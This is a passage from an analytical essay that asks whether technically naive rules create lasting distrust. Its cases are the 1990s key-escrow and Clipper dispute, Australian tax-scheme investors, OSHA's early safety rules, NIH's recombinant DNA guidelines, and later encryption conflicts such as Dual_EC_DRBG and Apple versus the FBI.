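In May 1997, 11 cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Diffie, published the most thorough technical criticism of the policy. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, did not attack any particular design. They started from what the government required of every design. The police had to be able to get keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. The system had to cover communications as well as stored files,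 and it had to work around the world. The authors argued that these requirements made any such system less secure and much more expensive, for several reasons:

- A second way in. Without a spare key, an attacker has to break the encryption or steal the user's own key. Key recovery adds another route, and since the system hides its use from the owner, the person with most reason to look out for abuse cannot see it.
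- Dishonest insiders. Staff who handle the keys may take bribes or give in to blackmail, and a government may abuse its access to help its own country's companies.
- Valuable targets. A firm that holds keys for thousands of customers is worth far more effort to a thief than any one of them. Splitting each key between two firms helps, but at least doubles the cost of holding it, and someone still has to put the halves together quickly.
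- Old conversations. A secure phone can destroy its temporary key when a call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording of it, including the callers. Key recovery works only if someone keeps the means to decrypt the call, and a thief may get hold of it years later.

The scale of the system made all of this worse. There were already more than 800 encryption products, and the United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys. For each request, the staff of a recovery centre would have two hours to check that the officer was real, that the court order was valid and that they were releasing the right key. Criminals can forge identity papers. Electronic identification would depend on keys too, so a thief who stole an officer's key could use it to request many more. The authors said that nobody knew how to build a safe system of this size, though they did not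 claim to have proved it impossible.

This is a strong argument, but the paper does not try to quantify the risks, and it leaves aside how many crimes the police might solve. Jarvis and Martin observe that officials were probably asking whether to accept the weakness in exchange for what the police and intelligence agencies would gain, rather than whether key recovery would create one. To that extent the two sides had different aims, and neither had made an error. But if officials believed that a worldwide system could meet the two-hour requirement and still protect the keys, and the paper was right that nobody could build one, then the officials had misjudged the technology.

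The authors also considered why researchers had found several flaws in Clipper since 1993. They attributed the flaws to the great difficulty of key recovery, not to incompetent designers, and wrote that the NSA might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world. Blaze thanked the NSA for its "openness and collegiality" in reviewing his work on Clipper, and he was later trusted to assess a prototype of another escrow device. Some of this may be professional courtesy, but these were the people best placed to recognise a technical error, and finding one did not lead them to conclude that the NSA was incompetent.

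### Foreign governments refuse

American companies said foreigners would not buy their products if the American government could get the keys. An international agreement might have solved this, with each country holding the keys for its own citizens. In early 1997 the administration asked the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries, to endorse the idea.

France supported key escrow, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. Britain was in favour until a new Labour government took office in 1997 and backed away. The OECD's guidelines did not endorse key escrow. Kehl and colleagues read the guidelines as a statement against it, though Jarvis and Martin say only that the OECD did not support it. The European Commission rejected the American proposals in October 1997, warning that people who feared surveillance might avoid electronic commerce.

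The administration never formally announced the end of key escrow. Jarvis and Martin date the decision to abandon it to about late 1997, but the government still formally linked some exports to key recovery after that. In September 1999, it announced it would lift nearly all restrictions on exports of retail encryption products, regardless of key length.

### Why the government gave up

Jarvis and Martin tried to find out which of four pressures had ended the policy: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the lawsuits over export rules, the deadlock in Congress, or the companies' fear of losing foreign markets. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they approached 55 people who had been involved. About 30% replied and just over 20% agreed to take part. The study names 11 interviewees. Jarvis asked each the same questions by video, normally in the same order, and compared their answers with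 documents from the time.

The interviewees mostly pointed to foreign markets. McConnell said industry was the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Denning thought it had perhaps played the largest part. William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, did not think there was a single cause, but he said everybody understood that the policy could not work if the companies did not want it to. Baker thought privacy groups would probably have lost on their own and that their alliance with Silicon Valley made them formidable.

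The other explanations had less support. McConnell described PGP as background noise. He also recalled that his committee's briefings to senior officials never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key escrow. Nobody put much weight on Congress, where several bills on each side had failed. Nobody named Blaze's discovery as the decisive cause either, although Kehl and colleagues and Foley both describe it as the end of Clipper. Jarvis and Martin point out that the government was still promoting escrow three years later. Both views may be right, since the original chip could have failed in 1994 while the policy continued.

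Unlike the others, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, did not see industry as a big influence. He thought the court rulings were the main driver, along with a wider public revolt over privacy that convinced the administration it could not win. Jarvis and Martin question whether someone in his part of the agency could have seen the companies' lobbying. Their doubt is fair, but it applies to others too. McConnell saw the policy from inside the White House, where companies were pressing their case, and may have heard less about other pressures.

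Baker accepted that the market argument had worked but was not convinced it was true. "Nobody looked too closely" at it, he said. An American company could perhaps have sold products in Turkey with the keys held there, under the control of Turkish courts. But no company wanted to try this, and nobody was going to rely on the NSA for a market study. Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital-rights group, also said the argument became almost impossible to counter, whether or not it was true. The refusals by foreign governments in 1997 suggest the companies had a point, but they don't show how many sales were at stake.

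The study is limited by its small sample of eleven people, who were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that some could not discuss classified matters and others had reputations to protect. Five had worked for or advised the government, four were privacy advocates or independent experts, and only two were from industry. None of the eleven came from Microsoft, which Baker said had led the lobbying.

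The study has a larger limitation as a test of the claim about distrust. Jarvis asked why the government abandoned the policy, not why the companies fought it. Officials may have given way to an argument about exports because they found it the easiest to accept. Jarvis did not ask whether companies had come to think the officials incompetent or dishonest.

### Did the errors cause distrust?

Clipper had technical errors. Users could defeat its access feature, so it failed by the government's own standard. Officials also misjudged the market when they expected people to buy phones whose calls the government could decrypt. These mistakes are enough to establish the first part of the claim, that the policy was technically naive. But much of what critics disliked, including the government's possession of the keys, was what officials intended.

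The timing suggests that those errors alone did not turn the companies against Clipper. The 26 companies objected a year before Blaze published his findings, so his discovery cannot explain their opposition. Some errors, such as the reliance on a single expensive chip, were visible from the start, but so were the costs. The companies had also long objected to export controls, and they may already have distrusted the officials behind Clipper.

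The companies' response to changes in the terms is more informative. In 1995 the government dropped the secret cipher and offered to let private firms hold the keys, which answered two of the main objections. Companies still refused, and the conditions would still have made their products hard to sell. In 1996 the government offered to allow exports immediately, and dozens of companies joined the alliance, even though the basic security problem remained. This is how companies following their commercial interest would be expected to act. The evidence is imperfect because the government changed several things at once and the companies may have been pretending to cooperate, but pretending in order to get a licence would also be following their commercial interest.

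The best evidence of distrust is Froomkin's account of a government survey that asked makers of encryption software how much the export controls concerned them. Many did not reply, because they doubted that the government would achieve anything of value on encryption. Commercial interest does not easily explain their silence, since the survey took little effort to fill in and the companies stood to gain if the results helped to change the rules. Yet the survey was about export controls rather than Clipper, and the companies may have lost faith in the government because it had ignored their complaints for years, which officials can do even when they understand the technology well.

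People without a commercial interest also objected, as the claim predicts, but most of their objections concerned honesty and power. Privacy groups feared that the government would misuse the keys, and a chip without flaws would have worried them at least as much. The secrecy and the decision to bypass Congress gave them more reason for suspicion. Hellman's complaint that the proposal was rushed and unworkable is closer to a charge of incompetence, as is Dempsey's recollection that, after the 1997 report, officials could no longer claim to know what they were doing and expect people to trust them. But Dempsey's organisation had coordinated that report, and he was describing its effect on the public argument, not saying that any company had changed its behaviour because of it.

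Academics had already clashed with the NSA in the late 1970s, when it tried to restrict their research. According to Foley, a group of academics, company representatives and officials then agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers could show the agency their papers before publication. Only one member dissented, and by 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers without trouble. Despite their distrust, researchers cooperated once the agency asked for help instead of demanding control.

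## What tax enforcement, workplace safety and genetics research show about distrust

The encryption dispute left little evidence of what companies privately thought of officials, but other fields offer more. An Australian researcher surveyed thousands of people who were in a long dispute with their tax office and measured how much they distrusted it. The US workplace safety agency adopted thousands of ready-made rules, some of them absurd, and later withdrew many of the worst. That comes close to a test of whether correcting errors reduces resistance. American geneticists accepted rules that proved much stricter than necessary, and most of them felt no lasting resentment.

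### How unreasonable rules could turn willing firms into resisters

Bardach and Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that the main trouble with regulation was the way officials applied it. They interviewed executives of large and small businesses, agency officials and inspectors, and found that inspectors who followed the text of a rule regardless of circumstances often did harm. Bardach and Kagan did not oppose regulation itself, and thought direct rules worked much better than substitutes such as compulsory disclosure or the threat of lawsuits.

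A rule can make sense for an industry as a whole and none at a particular site. Suppose every cutting machine must have a metal guard. In most factories the guard saves fingers. In a factory that already keeps the machine behind a locked fence, it only slows the work. The theory describes what may happen next:

1. The firm starts out willing to obey, because its managers accept the purpose of the rule.
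2. An inspector cites it for the missing guard and will not listen to the explanation about the fence.
3. The managers conclude that their good faith counts for nothing. The agency loses legitimacy, meaning that the people it regulates stop accepting that it is entitled to make and enforce its rules.
4. The firm withholds information, contests citations and does the minimum. This resistance, Bardach and Kagan argue, undermines what the rule was for.

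A technically naive rule could easily start this process, but so could a well-drafted rule that an inspector enforces too rigidly. A sensible inspector can also overlook a badly drafted rule. The theory therefore supports only part of the claim about naive rules. It explains why firms might come to distrust an agency, but the cause is more the regulators' stubbornness than their ignorance.

Katzmann (1983) admired the book in his review but wanted more data on how common such unreasonableness was. He also asked when a demand that seems unreasonable to some people is an unavoidable burden of pursuing a social goal. This objection is serious because an executive who has just paid for an expensive safety measure is likely to call it unreasonable, whether or not it was. It is therefore hard to tell distrust from commercial interest in interviews with executives.

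It is also unclear how many firms were willing to comply to begin with, and an unreasonable rule cannot have made a firm resistant if it already was. Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, doubts regulators' decades-old assumption that most businesses will comply willingly as long as someone punishes the few "bad apples". The share of willing firms probably varies widely. *Building Better Compliance* predicts more resistance where breaches are hard to detect and compliance is expensive, and suggests that resistance might even be the norm in hard times.

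### What Australian taxpayers thought of their tax office

Researchers have studied distrust of authorities more directly in work on procedural justice, which is the perceived fairness of how an authority decides and treats people, apart from the outcome. Their central finding is that people accept even an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the authority was neutral, consulted them and treated them with respect. *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* (Murphy, 2004) gives several examples. During a water shortage in San Francisco, residents' willingness to accept a regulator's decisions depended mainly on whether they thought it trustworthy. Executives running subsidiaries of multinational companies were more likely to carry out head office's decisions if they trusted head office.

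Murphy tested the idea on people who stood to lose a lot of money. During the 1990s tens of thousands of Australians joined mass-marketed investment schemes that promised large tax deductions. One of them, Oracle, ran personal development workshops. An investor put in A$10,000, borrowed another A$30,000 from Oracle's finance company, and claimed a deduction for the full A$40,000. Depending on the investor's income, the tax refund could reach A$19,400, enough to cover the A$10,000 and leave a profit of A$9,400. The investor had to repay the loan only out of the business's earnings, and so owed nothing if it earned nothing.

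Australia's Tax Office at first accepts the deductions people claim, but it can cancel them up to six years later if their main purpose was to avoid tax. In 1998 it decided that this was true of the schemes, and it announced the decision in June, according to Murphy's *Procedural Justice and the Australian Taxation Office*. About 42,000 investors received revised tax bills, with interest and penalties. Many were shocked and said the sellers, often their own accountants, had described the schemes as a legal way to pay less tax. Three and a half years later, more than half of the investors still refused to settle.

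The Tax Office had made no obvious technical error. Murphy points out in *Regulating more effectively* that it is often unclear whether such schemes are legal, but both court judgments issued by then supported the Tax Office's reading of the law. Investors were angry because the Tax Office had left their deductions alone for years and then demanded the money back with penalties. Murphy's work can therefore show whether unfair treatment leads to distrust and whether distrust leads to resistance, but not whether officials' ignorance leads to either.

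In 2002 Murphy sent questionnaires to a random sample of 6,000 investors and got 2,292 usable replies, a response rate of 43% excluding people who had died, moved or could not take part. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about the Tax Office, usually from 1 to 5. Some statements measured trust, such as whether it had misled Australians. Others measured how fair they thought its procedures were, and two measured self-interest by asking about its decisions, including how favourable they were to the respondent. Six more measured resistance, including statements that the Tax Office was impossible to satisfy and that people needed to take a stand against it.

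The investors' average score for trust was 2.40, compared with 3.03 in a survey of the general population two years earlier. That gap is about 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is large for an attitude survey. When asked directly, 89% of the investors said the revised bills had damaged their trust.

Murphy then calculated that self-interest explained 12% of the variation in people's resistance scores, and that trust explained a further 23%. The 23% excludes any variation that self-interest could also explain, because Murphy entered self-interest into the analysis first. Trust in turn depended mostly on fairness. Self-interest explained 17% of the variation in trust, and the fairness measures explained another 42%.

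Murphy also repeated the calculations using the size of each person's tax debt instead of the questions about self-interest. Trust still predicted resistance better than debt did, and debt did not predict trust at all. I think this would be the hardest result for a sceptic to explain away, if not for how Murphy measured resistance.

 If distrust were only a respectable excuse for not paying, the people who owed the most should have expressed the most of it.

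The study's weak point is its resistance scale, which measured attitudes rather than whether people had paid. Murphy describes the scale as reflecting doubts about whether the Tax Office means to behave cooperatively and benignly, which is close to a definition of distrust. Someone who agrees with the trust statement that the Tax Office takes advantage of the vulnerable will probably also agree with the resistance statement that it pushes people around. A statistical test did separate the two groups of statements, but part of the 23% must come from their overlap in meaning.

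The direction of cause is also uncertain because the survey took place after the dispute began. Some investors may have refused to pay first and found reasons to distrust the Tax Office afterwards. Murphy tested a model that allowed influence in both directions and found that distrust led to resistance but not the reverse, though she concedes that another model might also fit. Her interviews with 29 investors in the Goldfields region of Western Australia support the survey result. Many said they had defied the Tax Office because its procedures were unfair, but people who owe money have an obvious reason to say so.

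Murphy's *Turning resistance into compliance* helps with the timing by comparing the answers that 659 investors gave in 2002 and in a second survey in 2004. Those who thought the enforcement unfair were more likely to be resistant, and Murphy reports that perceived unfairness can also affect whether people actually comply with tax law. This is the closest her research comes to showing that distrust weakens later rules. But the evidence is still self-reported, and the 659 were only about one in eight of the investors she could have reached in 2002, so the angriest may have been the most willing to answer again.

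Procedure mattered less in an experiment described by Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. Participants imagined being a taxpayer with cash earnings and judged whether they would report them. Fair procedures and fair outcomes each made participants more likely to say they would report the earnings, and both effects were small to medium and almost equal in size. Because the researchers controlled what participants learned about past treatment, the direction of cause is clearer than in Murphy's surveys, but participants had no money at stake.

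### Would companies react the same way?

A taxpayer who feels cheated decides alone whether to resist. In a large company, lawyers and accountants work out what resistance would cost, and the managers who felt insulted may have left before the next rule arrives. Companies also deal with the same regulator year after year, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. These differences suggest that distrust affects companies less than individuals and fades faster in them.

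But there is some evidence from organisations. Murphy describes a study by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai of 410 Australian nursing homes, which inspectors rated on 31 standards and again about 18 months later. Homes were more likely to improve if their managers thought the inspectors had treated them with trust at the start. The study measured improvement by inspectors' ratings, which are much better evidence than a questionnaire about attitudes. However, inspectors may have been more trusting towards managers who were already trying to improve, and a nursing home with one manager is more like an individual taxpayer than a large company such as Microsoft.

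If the results carry over, they should best fit small firms and founder-run companies, where one person's feelings can decide what the company does. The early history of American workplace safety rules is a useful check because small firms were among the loudest critics.

### Four thousand ready-made safety rules

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and wanted it to start work at once. The law therefore required it to adopt existing safety guidelines, most of which industry committees had written for voluntary use. Business groups had urged this because they wanted certainty, according to Levin's *Politics and Polarity* (1979). OSHA adopted more than 4,000 general standards in its first year, according to Charles Noble's history of the agency, *Liberalism at Work*.

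Harter's *In Search of OSHA* (1977) explains how OSHA turned sensible advice into silly law. Its editors changed "should" to "shall" and often cut the words limiting when a guideline applied. One guideline had warned men cutting ice on ponds not to put it in their drinks because it might be contaminated, but OSHA's version prohibited employees from putting ice in drinking water. The rule on ladders ran to 22 pages of fine print because it had started as a specification for manufacturers. It gave the Latin names of suitable woods and required the upper section of an extension ladder to rest on the lower one. Other rules covered split toilet seats and coat hooks on lavatory doors.

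Despite this detail, the rules missed many dangers. Safety engineers thought the specific rules on machine guards covered at most 15% of the kinds of machine in use. OSHA required the ledge that supports the workpiece to be an eighth of an inch from the grinding wheel, and its inspectors issued 6,400 citations for breaches of this rule in one year. Yet OSHA set no limit on the wheel's speed, which matters much more for safety.

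These rules were technically naive. Congress knew that many of the guidelines were out of date and expected OSHA to replace them quickly, but it misunderstood how companies used them. While a guideline was voluntary, a company could ignore the parts that did not suit its machines. Companies lost that discretion when the guidelines became compulsory. Congress made this mistake even though the committees that wrote the guidelines had known the machines well.

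Enforcement then made matters worse, much as Bardach and Kagan's theory would suggest. Inspectors had to issue a citation for any violation they saw, so they could not visit a company just to give advice. Unions had insisted on this rule because they thought state inspectors had given plenty of advice but done too little to follow it up. The average fine for a minor violation was about $25, enough to annoy owners but too little to change their plans. Levin writes that inspectors met "instant hostility" from business owners who had previously dealt with the federal government mainly by filing tax forms.

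According to Harter, members of Congress were hearing more complaints about OSHA than about any other agency by the mid-1970s. From 1971 to 1976 they introduced an average of about a hundred bills a year to limit it. In 1976 President Ford told business owners in New Hampshire that he understood why they wanted to "throw OSHA in the ocean".

### What happened when OSHA dropped the silly rules

Eula Bingham, a specialist in occupational health, took over OSHA in 1977. According to the Department of Labor's official history, *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*, she worried about the agency's reputation for frivolous rules. In May 1977 she and the labour secretary, Ray Marshall, announced "Common Sense Priorities". OSHA would concentrate on serious dangers, help small businesses comply, and simplify its safety rules. In the meantime, inspectors were to ignore violations unrelated to safety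 or health.

The US Chamber of Commerce reported a generally positive response to the plan, and the main small-business association said Bingham was off to a good start. Attempts in Congress to cut OSHA's budget failed, and proposals to limit its powers lost support.

In 1978 OSHA revoked more than 900 of the original provisions. The published counts of 928 and 982 look like the same number with two digits swapped. Levin puts the total at about 1,000 and adds that most were subsections and clauses rather than whole standards, so it would be wrong to conclude that OSHA dropped almost a quarter of its rules.

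The friendlier response came soon after the announcement and well before the deletions. If six years of ridiculous rules had left employers with a deep distrust of OSHA, a press conference and a promise should not have been enough to win them over. Public praise takes little effort, and the business groups may have hoped to encourage a reformer, but they evidently thought cooperation was worth trying.

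It did not last. In 1978 the Senate voted to exempt many small workplaces from safety inspections, but the measure did not become law. In 1979 Congress exempted employers with ten or fewer workers in safer industries for one year. Senator Richard Schweiker then introduced a bill to exempt employers of any size from safety inspections if they had a good safety record. Several liberal Democrats backed it, and the 1980 fight over it was the fiercest in Congress since OSHA's creation. The bill died in committee after unions campaigned against it.

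### Why the attacks on OSHA returned

The conflict grew worse after OSHA began to remove the silly rules, so those rules are a poor explanation for it. Several other things had changed by then.

One was the cost of the health rules. Under Bingham, OSHA set new limits on lead, cotton dust, benzene and other substances, and for several of them it required the lowest feasible exposure. These rules could require companies to rebuild parts of their factories, so employers would have had reason to fight them even if OSHA had never issued trivial rules, such as the one on split toilet seats.

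Inflation rose sharply in early 1978, and President Carter made lower regulatory costs part of his campaign against it. The Department of Labor says this had little effect on prices but a dramatic effect on OSHA, which issued only one more health regulation under Bingham after 1978. The pressure on OSHA to limit regulatory costs came from the White House as well as from industry.

*Liberalism at Work* describes a broader business offensive in the late 1970s against social regulation, the kind that protects workers, consumers and the environment. Economists supplied critics with cost estimates, including Murray Weidenbaum, who put the cost to business of all federal regulation at $65 billion in 1976. Critics also attacked agencies that had never issued a rule like OSHA's on ice in drinking water, which suggests they were motivated by commercial interest or a general dislike of regulation rather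 than by anything OSHA had done.

Levin also thought that OSHA had inherited the whole history of distrust between American employers and unions, which even perfectly drafted rules would not have removed. Because the agency regulated what happened inside factories, every inspection could shift the balance between managers and workers, and unions could request one during a dispute over something else.

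The Schweiker bill is harder to interpret. It would have removed safety inspections but kept health inspections, although the expensive new rules were about health. That may mean that resentment of the old safety rules had survived. Schweiker, who had supported the original law, said that Congress had been wrong to make the Labor Department a policeman for every workplace, which sounds like Bardach and Kagan's complaint. But many businesses supported his bill only weakly because they thought it did not restrict OSHA enough. One would expect that if they were mainly concerned about the costly health rules, which the bill left alone.

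The errors may also have persisted despite the reforms, which Levin called largely superficial. Inspectors still made more than half their visits to small firms, which accounted for less than a fifth of serious injuries. Some employers may also have felt tricked, because Bingham turned out to be much tougher than the "common sense" announcement had suggested. If so, they distrusted OSHA because it seemed insincere rather than incompetent.

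Commercial interest mostly explains whether companies obeyed the rules. OSHA began with 400 inspectors for nearly five million workplaces, or about one for every 12,500. Fines were small and inspections unlikely, so Harter thought it logical for a company to do nothing until an inspector forced it to act. Companies would have had the same reason to wait if the rules had been good.

The silly rules probably made OSHA an easier target. In May 1977 three of Carter's advisers called the agency the leading national symbol of over-regulation and proposed replacing its safety rules with financial incentives. Unions objected, and Carter backed down. Apart from some exemptions for small firms, Congress never restricted the agency much, and *Liberalism at Work* notes that every substantial amendment to the original law failed. Opponents could use stories from the agency's bad reputation against it,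 but the lasting damage to its rules was limited and had other causes as well.

### Why geneticists accepted strict rules

Genetics research is a useful contrast because its first rules were very strict and later evidence showed that the danger had been overestimated. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions.

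The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that were in several ways stricter than the Asilomar proposals. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. They assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities like those for the deadliest germs. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, but private companies did not have to follow them.

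The evidence soon began to favour relaxing the rules. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not cause an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it. Government scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

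Some scientists were hostile to the guidelines. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to regard the whole exercise as a mistake and said so loudly for years. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had approved it, and later destroyed the results. Scientists who had accepted the guidelines from NIH also lobbied against bills in Congress that would have turned them into law, and none of the bills passed.

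Still, few scientists seem to have held a lasting grudge against NIH. They kept serving on its advisory committee and submitting experiments to it. In the 1980s the same committee began to review proposals for human gene therapy, so the strict first guidelines had not stopped researchers from accepting a new and more sensitive kind of oversight.

OSHA's rules also came from experts in the industry, so the scientists' part in writing the NIH rules does not by itself explain this. The two sets of rules developed differently afterwards. The industry committees had written advice, which officials turned into law without them. The geneticists knew they were helping to write binding conditions, and they could bring new evidence to a committee that had the power to change them. NIH made its largest corrections within about six years, whereas most of OSHA's original standards were still in force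 after the same length of time.

Commercial interest could explain much of this too. Laboratories depended on NIH for money and had good reason to stay on good terms with it. The alternatives to NIH's guidelines also looked worse. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments for months, and Congress might have gone further. Most importantly, NIH corrected the error in the guidelines and lifted their burden at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. If the rules had stayed strict after the evidence changed, there might have been many more scientists like Watson.

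### The evidence for each link

| Link | Tax schemes | OSHA | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule contains a technical error | No clear error | Yes, officials made voluntary advice compulsory | Yes, the guidelines overestimated the danger |
| The error produces distrust | Distrust was strong, but people blamed unfair treatment | Probably, together with rigid enforcement | Only among a minority |
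| The distrust outlives the rule | Unknown, as the dispute was still recent | Doubtful, as business groups soon welcomed reform | Little sign of it |
| The distrust weakens later rules | Some self-reported effect on compliance | Perhaps slightly, but cost and inflation mattered more | No, researchers accepted later oversight |

None of these cases shows technically naive rules causing distrust that then led to lasting resistance. Distrust was measured best in a dispute where officials had made no obvious technical mistake. The agency that made the clearest technical mistakes saw its critics soften within months after it promised to correct them. Unfair or rigid treatment is a more likely cause of distrust than ignorance, although the two often occur together, because an official who does not understand a technology will struggle to tell when an exception makes sense.

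The claim that distrust leads to weaker rules has the least support. How long an error stays in force may also matter. OSHA took about seven years to delete its most ridiculous provisions and faced a hostile Congress for most of that time, while NIH began relaxing its guidelines after two and a half years. These cases weakly suggest that quick correction prevents distrust from building up, but there are only two of them and they differ in many other ways.

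## What outlasted the encryption fight

Officials and executives change jobs, so distrust from the 1990s could affect rules written decades later only if something sustained it. The most likely candidates are campaign groups, the written positions of internet standards bodies, a small circle of experts, and products whose makers never hold the encryption keys. All of them still shape disputes over encrypted data. Their influence doesn't prove that distrust of the government lasted, though, because people may repeat an argument for thirty years simply because it is correct.

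### Campaigners, engineers and experts

An official's technical ignorance helped create a lasting organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In 1990 an FBI agent investigating stolen Apple software questioned John Perry Barlow, a rancher and songwriter. Barlow later wrote that before he could show he was innocent, he had to explain to the agent what guilt might be. He helped found the EFF that year. However, the agent was enforcing a law rather than writing one, and the result was a campaign group rather than a hostile industry.

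Two other groups, both founded in 1994, are still active. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) grew out of the campaign against the Clipper chip, and former EFF staff founded the Center for Democracy & Technology. Greg Nojeim of the Center wrote *Leverage the CLOUD Act To Protect Encryption* (2025) with Bob Goodlatte, who had sponsored a bill to relax the export controls as a congressman in the 1990s. EPIC (2025) lobbied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to keep a new security duty on phone companies. Its opposition to the Clipper chip had therefore not become opposition to all regulation.

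The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published its views in numbered documents called RFCs. Many of its participants work for technology companies.

- RFC 1984, from 1996: the IETF's leaders objected to export controls, short keys and compulsory key escrow. They thought such policies hurt consumers and businesses and gave the police a marginal or illusory benefit. In 2015 the IETF raised the unchanged text to the status of "best current practice".
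- RFC 2804, from 2000: the IETF refused to consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. It reasoned that laws differ between countries and that extra complexity makes systems less secure. It took no position on whether wiretapping was right or wrong.
- RFC 7258, from 2014: the IETF agreed to treat mass surveillance as a technical attack, whoever carries it out and for whatever reason, and to make it harder where possible.

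The IETF has held companies to these positions too. When it was revising the main standard for secure web connections, banks asked it to keep an older method that let them decrypt traffic inside their own networks. The IETF refused and left the method out of the 2018 version. RFC 1984 comes closest to calling officials misguided. The reasons in the other two documents would apply equally to a government that fully understood the technology.

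The same experts have stayed in the debate. In July 2015, all 11 experts who wrote the 1997 report on key recovery joined four new colleagues to publish *Keys Under Doormats*, a reply to renewed American and British demands for access. They repeated the older objections, one of which had become more pressing because companies now routinely destroyed temporary keys after use. They also pointed out that nobody had said which governments would get access to an app used worldwide. They expected such access to do more damage than it would have in 1997 because so much more now depended on the internet.

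Most of them wrote again in 2021, partly to oppose Apple's announced plan to check photos on its customers' phones for child abuse images. Apple dropped the plan the next year. People who raise the same objection against a company are probably not acting on a grudge against the government. Schneier, one of the 1997 authors, commented on Britain's demand to Apple, described below, in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026).

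But Foley quotes Ross Anderson, another co-author, who was struck that the lawyers at a 2015 meeting "had forgotten all the arguments from the crypto wars".

The effects of product design last even if nobody at the company remembers the encryption fight. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them or hand them over in readable form. Even a later chief executive who trusted the police completely would have no key to give them. Apple has used end-to-end encryption for iMessage since 2011, and WhatsApp finished introducing it in 2016.

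### The quiet years and the Snowden disclosures

On the whole, companies showed little sign of lasting distrust after the government liberalised the encryption export rules in 2000. If the 1990s had left them deeply suspicious, one would expect them to have encrypted everything once they could, but most did not. Google began to encrypt Gmail connections by default only in 2010, and Yahoo Mail followed in January 2014. Between 2007 and 2012 the large internet companies began supplying data to the NSA under secret legal orders. Yahoo challenged its order in court and lost. Commercial interest is enough to explain the delay in encrypting, since encryption took computing power and few customers asked for it. iMessage is an exception to this pattern.

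In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. For cryptographers, one of the worst revelations concerned a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST had made a standard in 2006. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. The weakness worked like this:

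1. The generator keeps a secret number, s. Its output is the first coordinate of the point sQ, with 16 bits removed. Its next secret number is the first coordinate of sP.
2. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ.
3. That person takes one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives a short list of candidates for sQ.
4. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and therefore the next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate was right.
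5. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces.

Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, and NIST told people to stop using the generator. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA, whose head had campaigned against Clipper, $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

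The NSA understood the mathematics better than most of the people who relied on the standard, and it was accused of bad faith rather than technical naivety. Companies would have had the same reason for distrust even if every rule of the 1990s had been flawless.

The later distrust may still be connected to the 1990s. Foley writes that the NSA stopped lobbying publicly for regulation and turned to "shadier technology". If it did so because key escrow had failed, the failed policy contributed to the distrust by changing how the agency behaved, even if no company held a grudge.

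Microsoft's chief lawyer, Brad Smith, wrote in December 2013 that government snooping might now count as an "advanced persistent threat", a term security staff normally use for the most capable hackers. This was a plain statement of distrust, but money was also at stake. Smith wrote that customers had serious concerns, and Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank, had forecast in August that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. The forecast was speculative, but it gave companies a strong reason to show foreign customers that they were independent of the NSA.

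Google encrypted the links between its data centres, which the NSA had been tapping. In September 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that the company could no longer extract most data from a locked phone. New distrust and new commercial interests would each have led to these changes.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that removed this limit so that a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 15 minutes.

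Apple refused. Its lawyers argued that an old statute on court orders did not authorize this one, and they relied on the code-as-speech rulings to argue that the government could not compel a company to write a program. But Apple had already given the FBI the phone's online backups. In another case, prosecutors said Apple had helped get data from at least 70 locked iPhones.

The day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had offered a way to unlock the iPhone, and it soon withdrew the case. No appeals court ruled on Apple's arguments. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not at first consulted all of its specialists, which gave companies another reason to doubt what the FBI said.

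### The British and Australian access laws

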